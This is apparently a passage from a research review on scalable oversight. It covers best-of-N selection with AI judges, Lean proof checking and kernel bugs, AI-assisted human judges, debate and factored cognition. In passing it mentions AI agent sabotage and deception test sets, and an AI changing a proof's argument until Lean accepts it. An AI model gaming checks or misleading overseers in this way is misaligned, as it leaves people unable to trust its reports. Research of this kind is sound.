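Coverage also has a ceiling. Let q be the chance that a single attempt at a given problem succeeds. Eight independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)⁸, which is 0.4% when q is one half and 66% when q is 5%. When q is zero, no number of attempts is enough. As the number of attempts grows, ε_prop therefore falls towards the share of problems that the policy has no chance of solving. Adding a different model lowers this floor only if that model can sometimes solve problems that the policy never solves.

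### Results on software and mathematics

Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested the procedure on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks with hidden tests that determine whether a repair works. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of the tasks in a single run. The researchers then had it attempt each task eight times and used further calls to the same model to select a repair, without showing it the hidden test results. This solved 76.4% of the tasks. Always selecting a working repair when there was one would have solved 79.0%, so the procedure achieved 78.3% of the possible gain over a single run. A weak model thus did clearly better with repeated attempts and selection than with one attempt, without help from a stronger judge.

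For 89% of the tasks that remained unsolved, none of the eight repairs worked, so there was no correct repair to select. Doubling the number of attempts to sixteen raised the perfect selector's score only to 79.2%. Sixteen attempts can't show whether the model has no chance of solving the remaining tasks or just a very small one.

Extra votes also stopped helping early. One vote per pair (without critics) gave 75.5%, three gave 76.2% and fifteen gave 75.9%. If the votes had been independent and the comparator had been more likely to be right than wrong on every pair, fifteen should have been clearly better than three. Repeated calls to one model probably make many of the same mistakes.

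Results varied widely across other tasks and models, as these percentages of problems solved show:

| Task and model making the attempts | One attempt | Simple rule | Comparator-based selector | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, harder competition problems (Qwen2.5-3B) | 48.8 | 58.6 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| GSM-Plus, word problems (Qwen2.5-1.5B) | 49.1 | 66.9 | 75.5 | 83.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming contests (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) | 70.2 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 81.0 |
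| SWE-bench Verified (Gemma-4-31B) | 56.0 | 62.6 | 61.0 | 74.8 |

The simple rule was a majority vote for the mathematics problems, the contest's public tests for programming, and similarity to the other candidates for software repair. On the two mathematics sets, the selector recovered 85% and 77% of the possible gain and easily beat the majority vote. A selector that compares answers can pick a correct one that only one attempt in eight produced, which a majority vote would discard. The judge on these sets was Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model than the ones making the attempts, so some of the gain may come from its knowledge of the problems.

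Comparing candidates also worked better than grading them one at a time. On GSM-Plus, critics gave the top score to more than one candidate on 56% of problems when there were two candidates, and on 93% when there were eight. With so many ties, selection by critics alone reached only 62.8% accuracy, below the majority vote.

On the Gemma repairs, the selector did worse than taking the shortest repair, which solved 62.8%. With another model's repairs, taking the shortest solved only 29.4%, compared with 53.8% for a random pick. On CommonGen, a task that requires a sentence containing certain words, selection lowered the success rate from 80.5% for the first attempt to 73.0% for the selected one. This happened because the comparator's preferences did not track whether all the words were there.

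In one experiment, researchers gave the comparator access to the rest of the program's code while keeping the set of repairs from the model Qwen3.6-27B fixed. The comparator's edge rose from 0.04 to 0.09, and the share of tasks solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%. Because the repairs were the same, the whole improvement came from better judging. Human overseers might also judge better if they could look things up.

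### Checking one answer repeatedly

A selector can also spend its effort on examining a single answer many times. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, considers a checker with some randomness in its verdicts. Suppose that it leans clearly one way on every possible answer, accepting it with a probability of either at least two thirds or at most one third. The majority verdict of N independent runs then goes against that leaning with probability at most e^(−N/18), about 0.4% for 101 runs. (This is the comparator's formula again, with an edge of one sixth.)

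Lu also proves that majority voting does not change which answers a checker accepts more often than not. Voting therefore makes the checker more consistent, which is an improvement only if its usual verdict is right. If a learned judge accepts a wrong answer two times in three, a majority vote over many runs will accept it nearly every time. For this reason, Lu holds that repeated agreement cannot validate a learned judge.

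The rule for combining verdicts also matters. If a checker accepts a wrong answer one time in four, a majority vote over three runs accepts it 5 times in 32, or 16% of the time. Accepting the answer if any of the three runs approves it raises the figure to 37 in 64, or 58%. Developers who keep resubmitting work until it passes are in effect using this second rule.

Testing many candidates creates the same danger, since each bad one is another chance for a mistake. If every wrong candidate has at most a one-in-three chance of passing a single check, Lu calculates that N ≥ 18 ln(M/δ) independent checks per candidate keep the chance of accepting any wrong one among M below δ. For a 1% risk, that means 83 checks for a single candidate and 209 each for a thousand, so the number of checks per candidate grows slowly. But each check needs fresh randomness. Suppose a hidden test consists of one question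 drawn from a hundred, and each of a hundred candidates can answer only one question, different for each candidate. A given candidate has a 1% chance of passing, but if developers try them all on the same test, one is certain to pass even though it is no better than the rest.

For some tasks, a simple program can be proven to favor correct answers over wrong ones. Nobody can prove this of a language model for every answer. For example, multiplying two large matrices, A and B, is slow, but testing a proposed product, C, is quick. If the entries are all 0s and 1s and the arithmetic is modulo 2 (so 1 + 1 = 0), one can pick a random list v of 0s and 1s and compare A(Bv) with Cv. A correct product always passes this test, and a wrong one passes at most half the time. A wrong product, however it was produced, therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty independent tests.

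### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs let computers check much harder work. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has so many steps that people generally leave the checking to a computer. Lean is a language for writing formal proofs, and each proof must pass a check by a small program called the kernel.

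The earlier formula shows why this is so effective. If a checker never rejects a valid candidate and passes an invalid one with probability ν, then β is at least 1 − ν. When ν is close to zero, a single check removes almost all of the selection error, leaving little more than ε_prop. Nearly all the candidates can then be invalid, provided an occasional one is valid.

Two experiments by Sunkaraneni and colleagues illustrate the checker's value. On 164 hard problems from miniF2F, which asks for proofs in Lean, a model generated five proofs per problem, and a second model chose between them without knowing whether Lean accepted them. Its choice was valid for 25.0% of the problems, up from 19.5% for single attempts, though a gain of this size could be luck. Choosing by Lean's verdicts would have raised this to 32.3%. On Blocksworld, a planning puzzle, a program that checks plans raised success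 from 59.5% to 99.0%. A committee of model judges did equally well but used about six times as much computation, measured in words and word fragments processed.

In October 2026, Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

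The work exposed errors in the published human proofs. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem was true but its proof was wrong. The agents found a different proof, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe in an accompanying paper, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

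Here an amplified system was more reliable than the experts whose work it started from. The AI agents did not need to be more careful than the mathematicians, because the kernel checked every logical step and rejected any proof with a gap. AI-written mathematics without such a check still contains ordinary mistakes. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, reports that three of the papers have been retracted because of a sign error, and that none of the three had Lean code. Three cases are too few to prove much, but they are consistent with formal checking preventing such mistakes.

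A checker can improve the search for candidates as well as the choice between them. In an experiment by Lu, a simple search program tried to repair small logic programs. When the checker returned an input that each failed candidate got wrong, the search needed an average of 10.4 checks to find a correct program, compared with 1,094 when it tried candidates in order. Both methods eventually found a correct program whenever one existed. Unfinished work is harder to check. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that for some problems, anyone can quickly verify a complete solution, but deciding whether a first step leads to any solution is as hard as solving such problems in general.

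### Mistakes in the checker

A proof checker is software and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, the claim that a simple rule, applied repeatedly, takes every positive whole number to 1. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, a separately written checker. The disproof was invalid and exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

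The logician Lawrence Paulson was sceptical, writing in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura replied, in effect, that a second checker still helps, because a false proof now needs two different bugs, and nanoda's bug had already been fixed in the current version. Checkers give less protection against each other's mistakes when they share parts of their design. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had carried over that part of the kernel's design.

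Lean's developers have since added checkers with stronger guarantees. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. AI models wrote both the program and the proof under close human supervision. Users still have to trust the set theory behind the proof, the official kernel that checked it, and the software that turns con-leche into a running program. The developers made a second version in another programming language to reduce the last of these risks. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. Breitner, who created con-leche, has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

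### Whether the statement says what people meant

Even a perfect checker establishes only that a proof supports its formal statement, so somebody has to confirm that the statement is the intended one. Xena gives the example of an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

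This slip is harmless because no proof of that statement could pass. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because a proof of it will pass. Around 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code do not state the accompanying paper's main theorem in Lean. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that Lean had checked the paper's main result, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

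Some statements take a long time to read. The classification of finite simple groups fits into a few lines of Lean, but those lines rest on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional groups that belong to no infinite family. The post describes Axiom's successful proof as by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against a definition that leaves out a real group, since the classification would then be false and unprovable. It is weaker evidence against a definition so loose that it lets in groups that don't belong, because a longer list makes the theorem easier to prove.

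If only the final statement matters, the steps between it and the axioms don't need the same scrutiny. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare parts of an AI-written proof with the papers behind it. The proof's final statement correctly requires a, b and c to be positive. Several intermediate results were narrower than the published ones or used different definitions, but none of the differences Asher investigated was an error.

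They matter more to someone who wants to know whether a written argument is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written one. Lean's check therefore covers only the formal theorem and does not show that the written argument is correct.

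With a proof checker, the overseer doesn't have to check 15,000 pages of reasoning, only a statement and its definitions, which a person can hope to read and understand. A transit plan has no such statement, so somebody still has to judge the plan itself.

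## What experiments with assisted human judges found

When no program can check an answer, amplification depends on people judging better with AI help than without it. To test this, experimenters give people an AI assistant and questions whose answers only the experimenters know. They then compare the assisted people with unaided people and with the AI working alone. Assisted people are often more accurate than unaided people, but rarely more accurate than the AI alone.

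*CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests workplace tasks rather than judging, found that people with an AI assistant did better than people alone but worse than most of the AI models tested alone. Twenty-one people each did eight tasks, four with the assistant and four without. Their work passed 59.6% of the checks with the assistant and 39.1% without it. In a companion study on 28 tasks, people with the assistant passed 59.4% of the checks, and eight of the eleven AI models that did the same tasks alone passed about 15 to 35 percentage points more.

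Comparing assisted people with unaided people shows whether the help improves human feedback. How assisted people compare with the AI also matters, because developers could train on the AI's own verdicts instead. If those verdicts are more accurate than the assisted person's, the main reason to keep the person is to catch the AI's mistakes, which developers would otherwise keep rewarding.

### Early results

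In the 2022 sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people with a chat assistant did better than they did unaided and better than the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reexamined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) to find out why. On the general-knowledge questions, participants were most accurate when they sent the model no messages, and they sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong.

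Hard questions probably prompt more messages, so this does not show that talking to the model did any harm. But it fits a strategy of answering the questions you know and copying the model on the rest, which requires no judgement of the model's answers. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers for certain, and the model is right 60% of the time both on those questions and on the rest. The person then scores 72%, 12 points above the model. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy gains only 1.5 points, and the person still provides no check on the questions they can't answer. The strategy would not have worked on the experiment's other task, questions about stories too long to read in the time allowed, and Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern there.

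In other early work, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2022 that people noticed more flaws in summaries when a model wrote critiques for them. OpenAI later trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. It did better than individual human reviewers, but Jain and colleagues point out that people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the mixed results of earlier experiments. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long stories. In 2023, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. A large 2024 study with AI models as judges found no consistent gain when the judge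 could see everything the debaters saw. Experimenters have since moved to stronger models and more realistic tasks, and several now report how the AI scores without any human.

### Opportunity and risk

Whether people can improve on an AI depends on where each of them goes wrong. Shi and colleagues measure this with two quantities. Opportunity, Ω, is the share of items on which the human is right and the AI is wrong. Risk, R, is the share on which the human is wrong and the AI is right:

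Ω = Pr(H = 1, A = 0), R = Pr(H = 0, A = 1).

H is 1 when the human's answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and A is defined the same way for the AI's answer. A router is a rule that picks either the human's answer or the AI's for each item. A perfect router, which picks a correct answer whenever there is one, scores Pr(A = 1) + Ω. It beats the more accurate of the human and the AI by the smaller of Ω and R.

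Shi and colleagues' unaided committees were right where Claude Sonnet was wrong in 12.7% of cases (the opportunity) and wrong where Sonnet was right in 15.5% (the risk). A perfect router between the two would score 78.0%, but one that always sided with the committees would score 2.8 points lower than Sonnet alone.

Help from an AI can make people more accurate but less useful for correcting the AI's mistakes. Imagine 100 items, of which the AI gets 70 right. An unaided person gets 50 of those 70 right and 15 of the other 30, for a total of 65. When shown the AI's suggestions, the same person gets 68 of the 70 right but only 2 of the 30, for a total of 70. The person can now correct only 2 of the AI's mistakes instead of 15, so the score of a perfect router, which picks the right answer whenever either the person or the AI has it, drops from 85 to 72.

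### Help with fact-checking

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, obtained the clearest gain over an AI working alone. Their raters judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. The AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence and took the majority verdict as its answer. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority.

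In the first round, 475 people recruited online checked the sentences without AI help. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had five or six ratings on average, and the majority rating was right 80.6% of the time. The AI was right 87.7% of the time.

The researchers then used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and the human majority's verdict otherwise. On the 280 sentences left to people, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The combination was therefore right 89.3% of the time overall, more often than the AI alone, even though the people had no AI help. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the result, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

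Next they tested ways to help people rate the uncertain sentences. They divided raters from the same pool into ten groups and spread those who had taken part in the first round evenly among them. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. On the 280 sentences, unaided individuals were right 69.3% of the time. The only group that clearly did better saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, and its raters were right 73.3% of the time.

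The other displays mostly failed because of over-reliance, in which people accept AI mistakes they would have avoided alone. Raters who saw the evidence, the reasoning and the verdict were right on about 85% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly, against 71.3% for unaided raters. But they did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences it had misjudged, which cancelled much of the gain. A verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. Quotations and search results alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and did no harm where it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% unaided).

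One group saw two complete write-ups that argued for opposite verdicts, as in a one-round debate. These raters neither over-relied on the AI nor benefited from it. They had twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored it.

With enough extra raters to take majority votes, people who had the evidence were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. This result depended on routing only some of the sentences to people. When people with AI help rated every sentence, they were more accurate than unaided people but not more accurate than the AI.

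Practice may explain part of the final gain from 89.3% to 91.3%, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round with the same pool, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Showing raters evidence no longer made a clear difference to their accuracy, and the full display with verdict and confidence lowered it. Routing the uncertain sentences to practised but unaided raters gave 90.3% accuracy, so practice alone could account for about half of the final gain.

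### Other tasks, and where delegation failed

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat this success on 1,886 items from nine test sets, ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception. More than 420 members of the public took part, and the AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers excluded one test set because the AI scored 98.3% on it. On the other eight, individuals were right 43.5% of the time, human majorities 49.9% and the AI 68.9%. The best router reached 69.3%. That gain was about four items out of 952, and the study was much too small to distinguish it from luck.

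The opportunity was 8.9%, so a perfect router would have gained far more. Routing was difficult because GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception tests, its confidence did not predict its accuracy at all.

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on the items where the AI was least confident. In one, people saw the AI's two likeliest answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7% on the same 122 items, which is less than one item lower. The help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's own answer was right, and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, where it was wrong. People tended to choose the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

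The other kind of help was delegation. GPT-5-mini divided each item into about nine subtasks, left those it was unsure of to a person, and combined all the answers into a final one. The results varied enormously:

| Test set | Human majority, unaided (%) | AI alone (%) | Change in human accuracy with delegation, on low-confidence items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (questions that need a web search) | 69.4 | 86.7 | +10 |
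| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 61.1 | 80.6 | +25 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 12.5 | 19.3 | +18 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 44.3 | 68.2 | −41.7 |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 83.3 | 81.7 | 0 |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 73.3 | 81.7 | 0 |
| SHADE-Arena (sabotage by an AI agent) | 42.2 | 57.8 | 0 |

Each set had so few low-confidence items that a handful of answers could account for any of these changes. On QuALITY, only 0.5% of the subtasks went to a person, so we can learn little about human judgement from the gain there.

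The failure on the deception tests has a clearer cause. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be misleading its user, the model produced subtasks about gardening and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so people had no chance to notice. The original amplification proposal has the human divide the question, but here the model did it, and the result shows how much depends on who divides the question.

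People could also contribute useful judgments on these tasks. Hidden Agenda was the only test set where the human majority beat the AI. People caught attempts at social manipulation that the AI missed, while the AI was better at recognising technical threats.

### Suggestions that spread the AI's mistakes

Shi and colleagues tested similar kinds of help on their 3,957 safety-related items. They recruited 416 raters and took the majority answer from committees of three. Some raters saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet. The researchers shuffled these answers and hid Sonnet's confidence to discourage raters from simply accepting Sonnet's top answer. Other raters worked through subtasks that Gemini had partly filled in.

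Overall accuracy differed little between conditions. Committees scored 62.5% unaided, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone and about 63.4% for Gemini alone. The comparisons between conditions are observational, so the help may not have caused these differences.

Sonnet's candidate answers hardly changed the committees' overall accuracy, but the effects were larger when items were split by whether Sonnet was right. The candidates lowered committee accuracy from 36.7% to 20.6% on items that Sonnet got wrong and raised it by 7.3 points on items that Sonnet got right. Subtasks showed the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 36.2% to 21.8% where Gemini was wrong and rising by 11.5 points where it was right. Sonnet's suggestions thus cut the share of all items on which the committees were right and Sonnet was wrong from 12.7% to about 7%.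 The highest accuracy possible from combining the two would therefore have fallen from 78.0% to about 72%.

Offering raters alternatives to Sonnet's top answer did not reliably correct its mistakes. When the top answer was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a lie detection test and 16% on an emotional understanding test. When tasks were split into subtasks, people often had little left to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers, and most people just reviewed them.

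The effects also differed by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a test about bias and fairness. Candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on factual questions, where the assistant could not search the web. Both kinds of help also made committees worse at recognising unsafe plans by AI agents, where an overseer's mistakes matter most. Unaided committees recognised 89.7% of these plans, compared with 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks.

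Routing each question to the human or the AI based on confidence did not make up the loss. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human help. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the routers averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human and the AI. Confidence was too weak a guide to which answers were correct. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the correct one 73% of the time and Gemini's 68%, compared with 50% by chance. For agreement within the human committees, the figure was 64%.

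### Checking that strengthens a wrong belief

Recchia and colleagues tested whether people would rely less on an AI if they could question it or do their own research. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar, and each had two possible answers. Few participants knew any of the subjects.

The longer version of their paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), describes an experiment in which 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. The model alone was right 75% of the time, significantly more often than the participants were after the conversation.

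Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, which is not a clear difference overall. But they were more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the same participants' probability estimates scored worse overall, so the result needs repeating.

Participants reached the right answer in 72 conversations about questions the model had first answered wrongly. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, people got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several of its replies. Some people can therefore expose an AI's errors by questioning it, but not often enough to make up for the times they talk themselves out of a correct answer.

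In the published main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. Before getting any help, they gave the correct answer an average probability only slightly above one half. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. One group also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. That group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, so neither group beat the model and the list did not help.

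Researching a question made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it and took this as support. Someone who knows little about evidence law may not recognise a contradiction, or know where to look for one. Experts reviewed the guidance GPT-4 gave on questions it had got wrong, and judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

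Attitudes towards AI also affect how carefully people check. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators reviewed labels that an AI had filled in. Those who liked AI less were more accurate, because they corrected more of its errors. Bonus payments for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

### Critiques of critiques

If an answer is too hard to judge, a critique of it may be easier to judge, and a critique of that critique easier still. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with 32 graduates, most of whom worked as data annotators. In a version without AI, people answered school mathematics questions correctly 66.3% of the time. Others who compared two of those answers before giving their own were right 82.5% of the time. People who also read two such comparisons reached 90.6%, and one more level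 of comparison raised accuracy to 93.8%. A majority vote among seven separate answers, which takes about as much work, reached 85.9%.

The researchers then had AI models write the answers and the critiques. They used harder mathematics questions and an English reading test, on which the models beat the annotators. The models were two versions of Qwen2.5, one about ten times the size of the other. All figures are percentages of correct answers:

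| Test and model | Person alone | AI's first answers | AI after two rounds of self-critique | Person with AI answers | Person with answers and one round of critiques | Person with answers and two rounds of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, small model | 43.8 | 46.1 | 50.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, large model | 43.8 | 63.3 | 64.1 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, small model | 34.4 | 52.3 | 64.8 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
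| English, large model | 34.4 | 65.6 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

People scored 11 to 38 points higher when they could read the AI's work than when they worked unaided. Their gains over the AI were far smaller. After reading everything the model produced, they scored between 0.8 points lower and 3.9 points higher than the model's own last round of critiques. One question is worth 1.6 points, so this is a difference of two or three questions at most. Unlike with human critiques, accuracy did not rise steadily with each level. The researchers had also removed questions that a model always or never answered correctly, so the tests left out the consistent mistakes that an overseer would most need to catch.

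### Debates with human judges

In a debate, the judge at least hears a case against a wrong answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o debated each claim, one arguing for it and one against. Both cited sources, and the judge could question them. For comparison, a single AI adviser argued for a randomly assigned answer.

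Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The adviser was persuasive whether or not it was right. Of the mistaken judges it correctly contradicted, 75% changed to the right answer, but 51% of the judges it wrongly contradicted gave up the right answer. Sceptical judges improved about as much from debate as mainstream ones did. AI judges that read debates did about as well as people by default (69.8%), and better when the researchers gave them human-like personas (78.5%).

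Carro and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 507 people and much stronger debaters, both copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The claims were about little-known developments in science and technology, and the debaters had no hidden text. By design, about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser with an assigned answer left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

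Guessing between the two options would have scored 50%, so judges went from somewhat worse than guessing without assistance to somewhat better with it. Five commercial AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored between 85% and 93% on the same kind of question before reading any debate, far above the assisted judges.

Combining several judges' verdicts improved accuracy. When the researchers pooled verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among judges who had already read the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Confident judges were also right more often. Of all judges who had read a debate, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

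The single adviser is a weak comparison in both experiments, because it argued for the wrong answer half the time. A developer would normally ask an AI for its best answer. Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no public test in which human judges of a frontier model did better with an oversight method than by reading the model's own best answer. Carro and colleagues' results do not show such an improvement either. Their debaters could probably have answered most of the questions correctly, and a judge who simply asked one of them might well have been right more often than any judge who read a debate.

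### When assistance raised accuracy

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, people and AI together usually did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by picking out the 280 sentences on which people were still more accurate. Their method works only if the AI is less confident when it is likely to be wrong, and it misses the AI's confident mistakes because people never review them.

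Help also has to make checking easier while leaving the judgment to the person. Xu and colleagues found that suggestions were most useful when they reduced the work of checking, for example by narrowing a long text to one specific hypothesis. On tedious tasks, people used the suggestions to avoid checking altogether. Quotations from web pages helped Jain and colleagues' raters because they could compare a quotation with a sentence and reach their own verdict. Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's might preserve more of their corrections. Shi and colleagues recommend testing this, particularly in cases where the AI is confident but wrong.

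Novices improved the most with assistance. People who started near chance improved by about 16 points after a conversation with GPT-3.5 or a debate between copies of Claude, whereas Jain and colleagues' raters stopped benefiting from even the best form of help within a few rounds. A display that helps beginners can hinder more practiced raters, so developers would have to keep testing it as their raters and models improve.

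Several independent judges did better than one, with or without AI help. Using several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and suggestions from a shared assistant make their mistakes more alike.

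## Whether many limited thinkers can do what none of them understands

Asking several people the same question can cancel out their separate mistakes, but it doesn't help when the question is beyond all of them. Amplification should work even then, because people can split the question repeatedly until each piece is small enough for somebody to solve without knowing what it is for. Researchers call this hope the factored cognition hypothesis. If some problems don't split in this way, repeated amplification will never solve them.

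### Why a limit on HCH limits every round

If distillation loses nothing, the system after any number of rounds amounts to a finite tree of people. HCH, the endless version, could reproduce any such tree by having the people at the lowest level answer without consulting anyone. So if no way of organising HCH would solve a problem, no number of rounds will solve it either. Critics therefore look for problems that even an unlimited number of copies could not solve.

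This limit is on what the copies could do if they organised themselves well. In practice, more levels of delegation might work less well than fewer, for example if the copies kept delegating questions they should have answered. The argument also assumes that all the knowledge comes from H, the person together with their tools. If those tools include a language model trained on much of the internet, the group starts with knowledge that no single person has, so its limit is higher.

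### A textbook and a random function

Christiano himself proposed a hard case in 2016. H has never encountered calculus and has one day to write a very good textbook on general relativity, with the help of copies in the same position. There may be no course of study that could teach even one copy the theory in a day. If so, the copies would have to write correct sentences about a theory that none of them understood.

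In Christiano's simplest design, one copy writes a hint for another. In later designs, every copy can create helpers, and a message can point to other helpers, so a short message can stand for any amount of material. The most general design adds a large shared memory and lets the copies run programs on it. With these tools, no copy has to remember the whole theory, but one still has to write the sentence that explains why mass curves space, and one has to notice if it is wrong. Christiano thought ordinary ways of collaborating mostly fail to address this problem.

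He could show that the limit is real in a simpler case. Suppose a person's brain contains a function f, which assigns 0 or 1 at random to every string of 0s and 1s. The only way to learn the value of f for a string is to read the string to the person, one digit per second, and ask for the value. Let the amplification procedure last N seconds, and let 𝓛 contain every policy that someone could carry out knowing f only for strings of up to N digits.

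Amplifying a policy in 𝓛 always gives another policy in 𝓛. The original policy depends only on the values of f for strings of up to N digits, and nobody can read out a longer string in N seconds, so the amplified policy depends only on those values too. 𝓛 is therefore the lower side of an obstruction, a line that no number of amplifications can cross. Extra copies don't help, because each one also hears at most N digits, and the values for longer strings can't be inferred from those for shorter ones. If the procedure lasts a day, N is 86,400, and the group can only guess the value for a string of 86,401 digits.

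Nobody needs to know a random function, but people might care about something just as slow to extract, such as what a person would value after a month of reflection. General relativity is different because the copies could write down all the evidence and mathematics behind it. They therefore lack no information in principle, and Christiano's argument about f does not show that they would fail. But they do lack a way of working with ideas too large for any one of them.

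### Workers who know only algebra

Yudkowsky made a similar case in an exchange with Christiano in 2018. He imagined workers who start the day knowing arithmetic and can master algebra before their time runs out at the end of it. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He chose this method because it has no everyday analogy. Acceleration helps people grasp second derivatives, but he doubted that any metaphor would let someone without calculus use the method in an engineering design.

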